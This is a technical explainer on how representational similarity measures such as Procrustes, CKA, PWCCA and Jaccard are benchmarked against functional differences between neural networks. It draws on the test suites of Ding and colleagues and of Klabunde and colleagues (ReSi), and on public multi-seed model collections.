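The survey by Klabunde and colleagues gives the limits. If the models' error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

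|e₁ − e₂| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(e₁ + e₂, 1)

Two models' disagreement rate is at least the gap between their accuracies and at most the sum of their error rates. The two models with 60% accuracy and 20% overlap in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* are at the upper limit, because 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Two very accurate models can't disagree much, so a raw disagreement rate should be reported with the error rates. One correction subtracts the lower limit from the disagreement rate and divides the result by the difference between the limits. Any two of the 100 BERTs disagree on about 7% of ordinary examples and have error rates near 16%, so they could disagree on at most about 32%. Their corrected disagreement is a little over a fifth.

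Cohen's kappa corrects for chance instead. If p is the share of inputs on which the models agree and c is the share on which they would agree if their answers were independent, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In *PolyPythias*, models of the same size had similar accuracy across seeds, but the kappa between their individual answers on two science question sets was only about 0.5 at the end of training. A suite built from these models would have much more to rank if it used disagreement instead of accuracy gaps, which are small.

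The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is finer still, because it compares the probabilities that two models give to every class. For one input, let P and Q be the two lists of probabilities and M their average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) ln(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) ln(Q(c)/M(c))

The sums run over the classes c, and the tester averages the result over all inputs. The JSD is 0 when the models give identical probabilities and at most ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose one model gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 and "dog" 0.49, while another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The models disagree on the label, but the JSD is only 0.0002. If the second model instead gives "cat" 0.99, the labels agree and the JSD is about 0.19. The JSD seems a better test of internal similarity than label agreement in both cases, because a tiny change inside a network can flip a borderline label.

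Language models that predict the next word allow a similar comparison at every word. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models with different seeds converge faster and more reliably on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. Testers should therefore find larger differences on text with many rare words.

The functionality also has to be within the models' abilities. On four of the eight multiple-choice tasks in *PolyPythias*, models of every size did no better than guessing, so differences in their accuracy are mostly noise. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, one of the Delphi language models, accuracy stays near chance in models trained with less than about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. For such models, a tester could use the probability of the right answer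 as f instead of accuracy.

### One reference or all pairs

Ding and colleagues explain in a footnote why they chose the most accurate model as the reference. A model with low accuracy may lie on the "periphery" of the space of models, far from the accurate ones and even further from other poor models that make different mistakes. If such a model were the reference, another model could be close to it in accuracy but function very differently.

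Two models' error rates limit how often they can disagree. If the reference has an error rate of 5% and another model has 25%, they disagree on between 20% and 30% of inputs, so the accuracy gap nearly determines how often they disagree. If the error rates are 40% and 60%, the gap is again 20 points, but the disagreement can be anything from 20% to 100%. The argument is therefore weaker when even the best model is poor. The best of the 100 BERTs got about 55% right on the relevant part of HANS, which has two possible answers, so a model 20 points below it could disagree with it on anything from 20% to 90% of the examples.

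*ReSi* compares every model with every other, so the score doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one reference model. Ten models give 45 pairs, compared with nine when the reference is fixed, though the 45 are not independent because each model appears in nine of them. But comparing all pairs brings back the problem that the footnote was meant to avoid. Two poor models that make different mistakes have an accuracy gap near zero, so a tool that correctly places them far apart loses points. *ReSi* has one test that uses accuracy gaps over all pairs and another that uses disagreement and JSD. The second suits all pairs better because its measures directly reflect different mistakes.

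### Grounding by prediction and grounding by design

In all the tests so far, the tester derives the true similarity of two models from their outputs, which Klabunde and colleagues call grounding by prediction. In the alternative, grounding by design, the tester trains groups of models in deliberately different ways and requires a measure to give higher similarity to models in the same group than to models in different groups. The layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues has this form, but each group consists of layers at the same depth.

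One of the *ReSi* tests assigns each class a colour and puts a small coloured dot at a random place in each training image. In one group of five models the dot always has the colour of the correct class, in another its colour is random, and in a third it is correct for 75% of the images. A network in the first group can learn to classify images by the dot and ignore the object. *ReSi* then computes every model's representations from the same test images, with randomly coloured dots, so a difference between groups can't come from the inputs. Other tests vary how many training labels are wrong or how heavily the training data was distorted. The last test compares layers of a single network and requires similarity to fall as the layers get further apart.

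There is no gap to correlate with in the grouped tests, so they need another score. The simplest is the conformity rate. For each model, the tester compares its similarity to a member of its own group with its similarity to a member of another group, and counts how often the first is higher. Take two groups, {A₁, A₂} and {B₁, B₂}, with these similarities:

| Pair | Similarity | Same group? |
|---|---|---|
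| A₁ and A₂ | 0.9 | yes |
| A₁ and B₁ | 0.7 | no |
| B₁ and B₂ | 0.6 | yes |
| A₁ and B₂ | 0.5 | no |
| A₂ and B₁ | 0.4 | no |
| A₂ and B₂ | 0.3 | no |

Each of the four models has one partner in its own group and two models outside it, which makes eight comparisons. One comparison fails because B₁ is more similar to A₁ than to B₂. The other seven pass, so the conformity rate is 7/8.

Klabunde and colleagues thought the ratio of between-group to within-group pairs could bias this rate, and added the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It measures how well similarity predicts whether two models belong to the same group. The tester ranks the pairs from most to least similar and, at each same-group pair, calculates the precision, which is the share of pairs up to that point that are same-group. Averaging these values is a common way to compute the area. Here the precision is 1/1 at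 the first same-group pair and 2/3 at the second, so the AUPRC is about 0.83.

Unlike a perfect conformity rate, a perfect AUPRC requires one threshold that separates all same-group pairs from all other pairs. Suppose a measure gives 0.9 within each of two groups, 0.6 between them, 0.5 within a third group, and 0.3 between that group and the other two. Every comparison in the conformity rate succeeds, but the AUPRC is below 1 because the 0.6 between the first two groups exceeds the 0.5 within the third. The AUPRC expected from random scores also depends on the number of groups. Three groups of five models give 30 same-group pairs out of 105, so random scores yield an AUPRC of about 0.29. Two groups of five give 20 out of 45, or about 0.44. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore a poor result with two groups and a somewhat better one with three.

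Grounding by design depends on training that produces different models, so Klabunde and colleagues checked whether it had. For the dots, they measured accuracy on images whose dots carried no information, where a network that relies on dots does badly. They dropped the groups trained with correct dots on 25% and 50% of the images because those groups' accuracies were not clearly separate from the others. In the language tests, BERT was so robust to typos and synonyms that they had to distort the training text much more aggressively.

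These checks protect the ground truth, but they also make the tests easier. A measure that separates the remaining groups can detect large differences in training but may still fail on smaller ones. Tests based on seeds and rank correlations cover finer distinctions, with less control over where the differences come from.

### Why a good tool should not score 1

Ding and colleagues expected correlations well below 1 on any single benchmark, even for a good measure. A distance has to reflect every important difference between two representations, while f measures only one. If two models both score 5 points below the reference on HANS, and one is also much worse at judging film reviews, a good distance should place that one further from the reference. A third model that scores 6 points below the reference on HANS but matches it in everything else should probably come closest, but a benchmark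 based on HANS alone would count that as an error.

A tool with a perfect score on HANS would only be an indirect way of measuring HANS accuracy. Ding and colleagues therefore wanted a measure to have consistently high correlations across many functionalities. Errors caused by what one functionality leaves out should vary between benchmarks, while a real weakness in the measure should recur.

The overall result depends on which benchmarks go into the suite and how the testers combine them. Ding and colleagues averaged the correlations with equal weight for each functionality, so a probing task with 120 representations counted as much as the HANS benchmark, with 1,200. *ReSi* ranks the measures separately for each combination of test, dataset and architecture, then compares the distributions of ranks. This prevents tests with different kinds of score from distorting an average, but a narrow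 win counts the same as a wide one. Neither suite weights behaviours by how much a particular user cares about them, so someone with a specific purpose should look at the separate scores.

### Public collections of models

Training the models takes the most compute. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 BERT models that differ in their starting weights and the order of the training data. Each model took about 4.5 days to train on 16 of Google's TPU v2 chips, or about 1,728 chip-hours, so the full set took about 43,200. A tester can instead download the whole release, about 68 gigabytes, and only do the fine-tuning. *ReSi* uses these models for its BERT tests.

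Newer collections, such as *PolyPythias*, cover models that generate text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) uses the Parc models, which also vary in architecture. They include Transformers, RWKV (a modern recurrent network) and Mamba (which reads text through a running internal state). For a given seed, all three architectures train on the same text in the same order. *DataDecide* (2025) varies the training text. Delphi, which the Marin team released in 2026, contains the largest models trained with several seeds.

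| Collection | Size in parameters | Seeds | What else varies | Saved models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base | 25 | stage of training, for 5 seeds | 165 |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million | 10 per size | size, stage of training | about 7,000 |
| Parc | 130 to 169 million | 6 per architecture | architecture, stage of training | 1,314 |
| DataDecide | 4 million to 1 billion | 3 | 25 training corpora, 14 sizes, stage of training | over 30,000 |
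| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 3 at each of 11 sizes | size, stage of training | 33 final models, plus intermediate ones |

The older collections have many seeds, so they suit rank correlations within one size. Delphi and DataDecide have three seeds, which give only three pairs, so a tester would have to combine sizes or corpora, which introduces confounders.

Public models still need checking before use. Two of the ten *PolyPythias* runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden jumps in training error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded runs whose error was clearly above the median for their size, which left six of the ten at 14 million parameters and eight at 410 million. A failed run is easy to tell from a normal one, so including it could make a weak tool look better than it is. But excluding too many runs removes the variation that the test needs.

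There may be little variation between models. Michaelov and colleagues found that the probabilities their models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 of training onwards, even between architectures. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much prediction error falls when one averages the predictions of models trained from different seeds. This gain would be zero if the models made identical predictions. In Delphi, the gain for the largest models was roughly half that for the smallest. It was higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text. A tester working with large models may therefore do better to choose an unusual functionality than to collect more seeds.

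## What did the first suite find when seeds, depth and pretraining varied?

Ding and colleagues scored squared Procrustes distance, linear CKA and PWCCA on four benchmarks. The table gives Spearman's rho between each measure's distances and the functional gaps. Where a benchmark covers several layers or kinds of image corruption, rho is averaged over them.

| Benchmark and what varies | Models | Functionality | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
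|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining seed, depth | 10 BERT base | QNLI probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| | | SST-2 probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 1, vision. Training seed, depth | 5 ResNet-14 | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| | | SVHN probe | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| 2. Pretraining seed, deleted components | 10 BERT base | SST-2 probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 3. Fine-tuning seed | 100 BERT base | HANS accuracy | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
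| 4. Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | 100 BERT medium | Antonymy accuracy | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| | | Numerical accuracy | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 4, vision. Training seed | 100 ResNet-14 | accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

SST-2 is the set of film reviews from the deletion trial, and QNLI pairs a question with a sentence that may or may not contain the answer. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs of everyday objects, and SVHN is a set of small photographs of house numbers. The vision rows have no PWCCA score because some layers have more neurons than there were images, the case covered by Kornblith and colleagues' theorem.

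The paper's main table puts two of the corrupted-image scores in the wrong columns, so the figures here come from its appendix. The error also affects CKA's average over the three vision rows, which should be 0.312, not 0.307.

### Depth and deleted components

In benchmark 1, accuracy on the QNLI probe rises from near chance in the early layers to about 75% in the best ones. A measure can therefore score well by ordering layers by depth, and simply counting the layers between two representations would probably also work well. PWCCA's lower scores are consistent with its failure in the seed trial.

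All the scores on the image version are lower. CKA is slightly ahead of Procrustes on Spearman's rho, but Procrustes is slightly ahead on Kendall's tau (on CIFAR-100, 0.376 against 0.359). These differences are too small to support a choice between the two measures, since which one leads depends on the rank correlation used.

Benchmark 2 has 14 levels of deletion, from an intact layer to one that has lost 767 of its 768 principal components. Ding and colleagues scored layers 8 to 12 separately and left out the earlier layers, where the probe performed near chance.

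CKA could score 0.75 despite hardly registering deletions in the earlier trial because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances, so even tiny increases count. Half of the 14 levels also remove 650 components or more, which is where CKA starts to respond. The mixture of seeds seems to lower CKA's score. The reference comes from one network, and in the earlier trial a change of seed produced a larger CKA distance than the deletion of almost any number of components. A badly damaged layer from the reference's own network can therefore lie closer to the reference than an intact layer from another network. The gap between the measures is wider than average in BERT's last layer, where PWCCA scored 0.96, Procrustes 0.93 and CKA 0.77.

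### Fine-tuning seeds and HANS

On the 100 fine-tuned BERTs of McCoy and colleagues, all three measures had a correlation of about 0.5 with HANS accuracy. If there are no ties, a Kendall's tau of t means that a measure orders (1 + t)/2 of all pairs correctly. Procrustes had an average tau of 0.40, so for two BERTs picked at random, it places the one with the larger HANS gap further from the reference about 70% of the time. The figure is 71% for PWCCA and 66% for CKA, compared with 50% for guessing.

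This result shows that activations on ordinary sentences contain some information about how a model will behave on unusual ones. Ding and colleagues concluded that similarity measures can detect differences in out-of-distribution behavior without out-of-distribution data.

That is true of the distances but not of the whole procedure, because the reference is the model with the highest HANS accuracy, which can't be identified without HANS scores. Someone with only ordinary data would not know which model to measure from. If they started from a mediocre model, a large distance could mean that the other model generalises better or worse.

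The scores depended strongly on depth, which the averages don't show. At layer 7 all three measures scored about 0.65, with CKA marginally ahead. At the last layer PWCCA still scored 0.57 and Procrustes 0.47, but CKA scored only 0.19. One possible reason is that fine-tuning makes the last layer's largest components separate the three answers of the inference task. All 100 models do that about equally well on ordinary sentences, so a measure that depends on the largest components would find little difference between them. The later layers account for much of CKA's low average on this benchmark, and a researcher who compared only final layers, as many do, would get a much worse impression of CKA than one who compared middle layers.

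### The challenge set

The language half of benchmark 4 measures the accuracy of BERT medium, which has 8 layers of 512 neurons, on two stress tests for natural language inference. The Antonymy test contains pairs of sentences that contradict each other because one word has been swapped for its opposite, and the Numerical test requires reasoning about quantities.

The scores were much lower than on HANS. Procrustes had a tau of 0.18 on Antonymy, so it ordered about 59% of pairs correctly. On Numerical, CKA was the best of the three, with 54% of pairs ordered correctly. The 100 image classifiers in the vision half averaged 90.2% accuracy on clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On corrupted images, Procrustes ordered 52% of pairs correctly on average, and its rho for individual corruptions ranged from −0.23 for altered contrast to 0.17 for one type of noise.

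The paper's introduction describes a challenge set on which no measure does statistically better than chance. This description fits the Numerical test better than the Antonymy test, where Procrustes and CKA scored between 0.14 and 0.33 at every layer except the last. The last layer was again a poor choice for comparing models, with scores falling to 0.08 and 0.004, respectively.

Ding and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the weak results. The first is that OOD accuracy varied less than in benchmark 3. When models differ by only a few points, other differences between them have more influence on the order of the distances. The second is that it may be harder for a measure to account for variation in pretraining and fine-tuning at once.

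The image classifier results suggest that neither explanation is complete. The classifiers' accuracies on images with altered contrast ranged from roughly 40% to 65%. That range is narrower than on HANS but not negligible, yet both measures did worst on this corruption. These networks also have a single seed each, with no separate pretraining and fine-tuning stages, and their scores are still among the lowest in the suite.

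In both halves of benchmark 4, most of the models share no trained weights. All the BERTs in benchmark 3 started from the same pretrained network, so any distance between them comes from fine-tuning, as does their difference on HANS. In the language half of benchmark 4, the reference model shares its pretrained weights with only nine others. The remaining 90 differ from it in everything that pretraining can change, and most of those differences probably have nothing to do with antonyms or numbers. A measure that adds up all differences may therefore give a distance that is accurate but only weakly related to the behaviour in question.

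Two simple experiments, neither of which is in the original paper, could help to separate these explanations. One would score the measures on a subset of the 100 BERTs with a narrow range of HANS accuracies, to see how far the correlations fall. The other would score them separately on each of the ten groups of ten models that share pretrained weights, although a correlation across ten models is very noisy.

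The low scores can be improved. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) raised them to 0.41 on Antonymy and 0.20 on Numerical with a measure that combines several layers.

### Why Procrustes was the most consistent

Procrustes ranks first on only one of the six language rows, Antonymy, and second on the other five. Its consistency shows in how little it loses to the winner:

| Measure | Average rho over the six language rows | Largest shortfall from the best measure |
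|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.580 | 0.05 (Numerical) |
| CKA | 0.557 | 0.12 (deleted components) |
| PWCCA | 0.544 | 0.11 (QNLI probe) |

The averages are less informative than the shortfalls because they depend on which benchmarks are included and how they are weighted. Without the deletion benchmark, Procrustes's lead over CKA shrinks from 0.023 to 0.005. If each of the four benchmarks has equal weight, instead of each row, PWCCA moves ahead of CKA. Procrustes comes first in both cases, as it does in the original average.

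This result was awkward for the field because the formula for the Procrustes distance dates from 1966. Ding and colleagues pointed out that the papers introducing SVCCA and PWCCA did not mention it and that Kornblith and colleagues discussed it only in an appendix. Researchers aligning word representations across languages had used it and preferred it to CCA. Ding and colleagues warned that, without systematic tests, a field may undervalue classical methods simply because newer ones exist.

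To explain the result, Ding and colleagues considered two representations with the same principal directions, so that they differ only in how strongly the activations vary along each one. Let s₁, s₂, … be the singular values of one representation and t₁, t₂, … those of the other. The distances then become:

- Procrustes: Σ (sᵢ − tᵢ)²
- CKA: 1 − Σ sᵢ²tᵢ² / √(Σ sᵢ⁴ × Σ tᵢ⁴)
- CCA, in all its versions: 0, provided that none of the singular values is zero

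The paper suggests that CKA tracks OOD accuracy less well because of its fourth powers, which let the largest singular values dominate.

The argument fits the deletion benchmark well for CKA and Procrustes. It applies less well to CCA, because deletion sets some singular values to zero, which CCA fully detects. None of the four benchmarks rescales a layer's components without deleting any, the case where CCA would fail completely.

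The appendix also contains results that sensitivity to small components doesn't explain. On HANS, CKA was slightly ahead at layers 6 and 7, although its formula is no more sensitive to small components there than elsewhere. On the QNLI probe, mean CCA scored 0.85 and PWCCA scored 0.76. If CCA does badly on depth because it overweights small components, mean CCA should have done worse than PWCCA, which was designed to reduce their weight. According to the main text, PWCCA performed far better than mean CCA, whose results appear only in the appendix. But in those results, mean CCA has practically the same average over the six language rows (0.54) and is ahead on four of them. PWCCA's clear advantage is on deleted components, where it scored 0.87 against 0.75.

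The formulas explain some of the ranking, mainly on the deletion benchmark. The general claim that Procrustes strikes a good balance between CKA and CCA describes the scores and might not hold for other models.

Ding and colleagues acknowledged that they had covered only a handful of model variations and behaviours and might have missed other important considerations. They hoped for a much larger collection of benchmarks. The models are also small by 2026 standards. BERT base has about 110 million parameters, while the largest Delphi model has 9.7 billion and is itself far from the biggest in use. BERT also doesn't generate text, so the suite includes nothing that most people would now call a language model.

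### Later uses of the suite

Ding and colleagues published their code, which other researchers can use to test new measures, as the survey by Klabunde and colleagues notes. The 2022 paper *GULP* used it to test a new family of distances, also called GULP. A GULP distance is large if the best linear predictions from two representations could differ a lot on some task. A setting called λ penalises predictions that rely on large weights, which reduces the influence of small components. With λ = 0 the distance is equivalent to a form of CCA, and with a large λ it behaves more like CKA.

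*GULP* (2022) reports results on three of the language benchmarks, using 50 of the 100 BERTs for HANS. On the layer-depth benchmark, GULP with a large λ correlated best with QNLI probe accuracy, ahead of CKA. CCA, PWCCA, Procrustes and GULP with a small λ had the highest correlations on HANS. No distance had a large correlation on the challenge set.

Since the models were largely the same, this is a check on the calculations more than independent evidence about neural networks. But it adds to the original result, because one formula covers the range between CCA and CKA, and the best value of its setting, λ, depends on the benchmark. Ignoring small components helps when the task is to identify a layer's depth regardless of seed, but hurts when the task is to find differences caused by fine-tuning seeds. A user would have to know which kind of difference mattered before choosing λ.

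Two pictures that look alike tend to produce similar activations in almost any network, so part of a CKA score reflects the pictures rather than what the networks have learned. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) removes this effect before computing CKA. In tests on corrupted images with ResNet-18, a somewhat larger image classifier, the corrected version correlated better with OOD accuracy than plain CKA at all five levels of corruption, especially the more severe ones. Some of the weakness on the vision benchmark may therefore come from the measures themselves rather than from a lack of relevant information in the representations.

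The suite also does not show whether the measures reflect what a layer contains or what the network does with it. The highest scores come from benchmarks that use probe accuracy and the lowest from those that use OOD accuracy, but these benchmarks also differ in which models they use and how those models vary, so the comparison is not fair.

Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, ablated (switched off) groups of units inside a network. For each ablation, they directly compared the change in what a linear classifier could decode from the representation with the change in the network's own performance. These effects can differ. For example, a layer may contain information about a photograph's background that a linear classifier can read easily but no later layer uses. Removing that information would lower the classifier's accuracy without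 changing the network's answers.

Hayne and colleagues found that every measure they tested was more sensitive to changes in decodable information than to changes in performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than versions of CCA adapted to reduce noise, but their advantage was smaller when the measures were judged by network performance. The result for Procrustes agrees with the earlier suite.

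The ablation design has an advantage over a collection of seeds because the experimenter causes the change in behaviour and knows which units produced it. Its drawback, shared with the deletion benchmark, is that the damaged networks are artificial. Still, the result offers another possible reason for the low scores on the challenge set. These measures compare everything a layer represents, including information the rest of the network never uses, while stress-test results depend only on the information that reaches the output.

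## Do the rankings hold across architectures and kinds of data?

Ding and colleagues tested a handful of measures, mostly on BERT models and small image classifiers, so their ranking might not hold for other networks. *ReSi*, which Klabunde and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets.

Four of the architectures are graph networks, which classify each node in a graph using its own features and those of its neighbours. Their datasets are Cora and OGBN-Arxiv, where the nodes are papers and the links are citations, and Flickr, where the nodes are photographs and the links are shared properties such as location. The three language models are BERT, ALBERT (a variant whose layers all share the same weights) and SmolLM2-1.7B, a text-generating model with 1.7 billion parameters. Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned them on SST-2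 and on MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset. The seven image classifiers are three sizes of ResNet, two of the older VGG networks and two Vision Transformers (ViTs). Their datasets are CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which consists of 100 randomly selected ImageNet classes.

### The six tests

The first two tests use grounding by prediction. For each architecture and dataset, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models with different seeds and compared all 45 pairs. In the accuracy test, a measure succeeds if it assigns lower similarity to the representations of pairs with larger accuracy gaps. The output test uses the same models but replaces the accuracy gap with the disagreement rate or the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two models' predictions. The score for both tests is Spearman's rho, and higher is better.

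The next three tests use grounding by design, with five models in each group. A measure succeeds if it distinguishes the groups, and the main score is the AUPRC.

For label randomisation, the groups differ in how many training labels are wrong. A network can only learn a random label by memorising the example, so it should develop a different representation from a network that learns the real classes. The wrong labels come from the existing classes in the graph and image datasets, but in the language datasets they are five new labels unrelated to the text.

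The shortcut test gives each training example a hint about its class, and the groups differ in how often the hint is right. The hint is a coloured dot in images, an extra feature indicating a class in graph nodes, a special symbol for a class at the start of BERT's sentences, and an answer included in SmolLM2's prompt. Film reviews have only two classes, so a hint that was always wrong would reveal the label as reliably as one that was always right. The weakest hint for film reviews is therefore right 55.8% of the time, the share of the larger class.

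In the augmentation test, the groups differ in how heavily the training data was distorted. Graph networks train on graphs with some links removed in each round, language models on sentences with words swapped, deleted or replaced by synonyms, and image classifiers on noisy pictures. All the representations come from clean test data. SmolLM2 has no augmentation test, and Klabunde and colleagues left out the ViTs because their accuracies didn't separate into groups.

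| Test | Graph networks | BERT on SST-2 | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label randomisation | 0, 25 and 100% of labels | 0, 75 and 100% of labels | 0, 50 and 75% of labels |
| Shortcut (how often the hint gives the true class) | 0, 50 and 100%, otherwise random | 55.8, 88.9 and 100% | 0, 75 and 100%, otherwise random |
| Augmentation | 0, 20 and 80% of links removed | 0 and 100% of words altered | three strengths of noise |

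The sixth test, layer monotonicity, compares layers within one network. It requires, for example, that layers 2 and 5 be at least as similar as layers 1 and 6, because more processing steps separate layers 1 and 6. The main score is the rank correlation between a pair's similarity and the number of layers separating the pair. Many networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, so Klabunde and colleagues took representations only from points that no skip connection bypasses. Their graph networks had too few layers for this test, so they trained deeper ones.

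### No measure wins everywhere

In the overall ranking by Klabunde and colleagues, CKA comes first in language, eighth in vision and eleventh in graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, does best in vision. Procrustes stays in the top half in all three domains, though this is weaker consistency than Ding and colleagues found. SVCCA and RSA are popular but don't stand out.

These ranks leave out a lot of variation. The table shows five measures on BERT models fine-tuned on SST-2. The last column is the difference in concentricity, a single statistic for how closely each input's activations align in direction with the average.

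| Test | PWCCA | Procrustes | CKA | Jaccard | Concentricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Output difference (JSD) | −0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.54 | −0.02 |
| Label randomisation | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Shortcut | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Augmentation | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Layer monotonicity | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

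Procrustes scores −0.14 in the first row and 0.40 in the second. Both rows use the same ten models and representations, and differ only in how they define a functional difference. Two models with equal accuracy that get different reviews wrong are functionally different only under the second row's definition.

Even the two versions of the output test can give different results. On MNLI, for the same ten BERTs, Procrustes scored 0.26 with JSD and −0.02 with the disagreement rate, and PWCCA scored 0.22 and −0.37. Second-order cosine similarity, which compares how close each input is to its nearest neighbours, scored higher with the disagreement rate (0.55) than with JSD (0.16). A researcher who wants a measure that tracks predictions therefore has to decide whether that means probabilities or final answers.

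Concentricity detects memorised labels almost perfectly but does poorly on most of the other differences between models. On memorised labels, this one crude number works better than CKA and Procrustes, which compare the whole geometry. Those two measures subtract each neuron's average activation first, which removes the average direction that concentricity depends on.

Jaccard scores 0.39 on augmentation, which is no better than chance (about 0.44 for two groups). It scores 0.64 on shortcuts, tied for the best among all 24 measures, but still puts many pairs in the wrong order.

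The image version of the shortcut test is much easier than the BERT version. On ResNet18 with ImageNet-100, half of the 24 measures scored 1.00. *ReSi* gives tied measures the best rank in their group, so a test like this hardly affects the order of the good measures. The BERT version is likely harder in part because two of its groups had hints that were right 88.9% and 100% of the time, and these groups probably learned similar things.

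The accuracy test, by contrast, produced hardly any ranking on ImageNet-100 that could carry over to other models. Of its 164 correlations, 12 passed the 5% significance threshold, when chance alone would produce about eight, and four of the 12 had the wrong sign. The ten classifiers of each type differ only in seed, and their accuracy gaps may be too small for any measure to detect.

### The same test on different architectures

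The ranking can change even when the test stays the same. The next table gives the correlation with JSD for one dataset in each domain. Khandait and Gerken reprint the image scores from *ReSi*.

| Dataset | Architecture | Procrustes | CKA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| | ALBERT | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| | SmolLM2 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Flickr | GCN | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
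| | GraphSAGE | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| | GAT | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet18 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| | ResNet34 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| | ResNet101 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| | VGG11 | −0.02 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| | VGG19 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.33 |
| | ViT-B/32 | −0.26 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| | ViT-L/32 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.30 |

Each of the three measures ranks first on one of the three language models. Jaccard, which ranks first in vision overall, leads on five of the seven image classifiers. But it scores 0.47 on the smaller ViT and −0.30 on the larger one, though the two differ mainly in size. Some of these differences are probably noise, because each score is based on only ten models.

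Others may result from how the models were trained. Permutation Procrustes is a stricter version of Procrustes that can reorder the neurons but not rotate the cloud of points. On SST-2 it scored 0.79 with JSD for ALBERT and 0.04 for BERT. All the ALBERTs started from the same pretrained weights, so the twelfth neuron of one still corresponds to the twelfth neuron of another, and the measure doesn't need to rotate anything. The BERTs came from different pretraining runs and have no such correspondence. This can't be the full explanation, because on MNLI the same measure scored 0.04 for ALBERT too.

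The scores also depend on how a layer's activations are turned into a table. A language model produces a separate set of activations for each word or word fragment in a sentence. *ReSi* normally uses the set that feeds the classifier, but Klabunde and colleagues repeated the BERT and ALBERT tests using the average over the whole sentence. On the shortcut test with BERT and MNLI, this raised PWCCA's score from 0.56 to 0.83 and lowered CKA's from 0.59 to 0.53.

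The problem is greater for image networks, because their inner layers have activations for every position in the picture. In the layer monotonicity test, Klabunde and colleagues averaged these down to a 7 × 7 grid. For most measures, they then treated each position as a set of extra neurons. For measures that need more inputs than neurons or would have taken too long, they treated the positions as extra inputs and kept only a sample. They call this treatment suboptimal. PWCCA scored 1.00 on this test for BERT and GraphSAGE but 0.11 for ResNet18, and it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from the network and how much from the treatment of positions.

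### Preprocessing and settings

Two of the 24 measures differ only in how they prepare the tables of activations. Orthogonal Procrustes centres each table and scales it to size 1, as Ding and colleagues did. The Procrustes size-and-shape distance only centres each table, so it also counts differences in the overall strength of the activations.

| Model and test | Scaled to size 1 | Original size |
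|---|---|---|
| BERT on SST-2, label randomisation | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| BERT on SST-2, augmentation | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| GraphSAGE on Flickr, output difference (JSD) | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| ResNet18 on ImageNet-100, augmentation | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Choosing whether to scale the representations matters as much as choosing between Procrustes and CKA. Scaling assumes that their overall size is irrelevant to what a network has learned. Klabunde and colleagues suggest using the tests to check such assumptions, since consistently worse results after scaling would mean that size probably carries meaning. It seems to carry meaning in networks that memorised random labels, at least in BERT. In the GraphSAGE networks, size adds a difference unrelated to their predictions.

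The count of 24 measures also slightly overstates their variety. The angular shape metric and orthogonal Procrustes are both monotonic functions of the nuclear norm of AᵀB, so in theory they always put pairs in the same order, and in practice their scores are nearly always identical. GULP is tested only with λ = 0, which makes it a form of CCA. It does about as badly as PWCCA, but this isn't evidence against larger values of λ. Klabunde and colleagues mostly took such settings from the papers that introduced the measures and didn't test alternatives.

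### Recommendations by domain

Klabunde and colleagues recommend nearest-neighbour measures for graph networks, CKA or distance correlation for language models, and Jaccard similarity for image models. They found that measures based on CCA, topology or simple statistics generally do worse, but note that these can still suit a particular purpose, as concentricity does.

They also advise readers who care about one kind of difference to look at the test for it. For agreement with a model's outputs, they recommend RSA for graphs, distance correlation for language and Jaccard for vision. The advice for graphs therefore changes with the purpose, as RSA is not a neighbour measure. It can also change for language, where CKA is their general choice. A researcher who wants to know whether two BERTs rely on the same shortcut would do better with Jaccard, which scored 0.64 on SST-2 against CKA's 0.38.

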